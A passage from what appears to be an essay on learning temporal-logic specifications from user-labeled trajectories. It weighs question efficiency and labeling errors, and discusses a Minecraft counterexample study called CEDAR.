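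In the running example, one yes-or-no answer about a robot that visits B, then A, then B again is enough to determine whether the user wants the looser formula or the stricter one with ¬b U a. The user doesn't have to read either formula. If each sequence were chosen so that the answer eliminated half of the candidates, 20 answers would be enough to choose among a million formulas.

This differs from what Hurley and colleagues tested. Their participants had to invent trajectories, and three winning ones don't prove that a specification is valid. People seem to overlook the trajectory on which two formulas disagree, but software can search for it.

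A single wrong label can eliminate the intended formula, and a user who mislabels 5% of sequences at random has a 36% chance of labeling 20 in a row correctly. Software could reduce this risk by asking for important labels more than once, but that won't help if the user has misunderstood what the trajectory shows.

*CEDAR* (2026) used human counterexamples to learn automata for rules in the video game Minecraft. "Sleep at night" took eight counterexamples and "mining only at night" took five. One of the paper's authors supplied all of them, so the experiment doesn't show whether other people would have interpreted the rules the same way. For example, two users could easily disagree about whether dusk counts as night.
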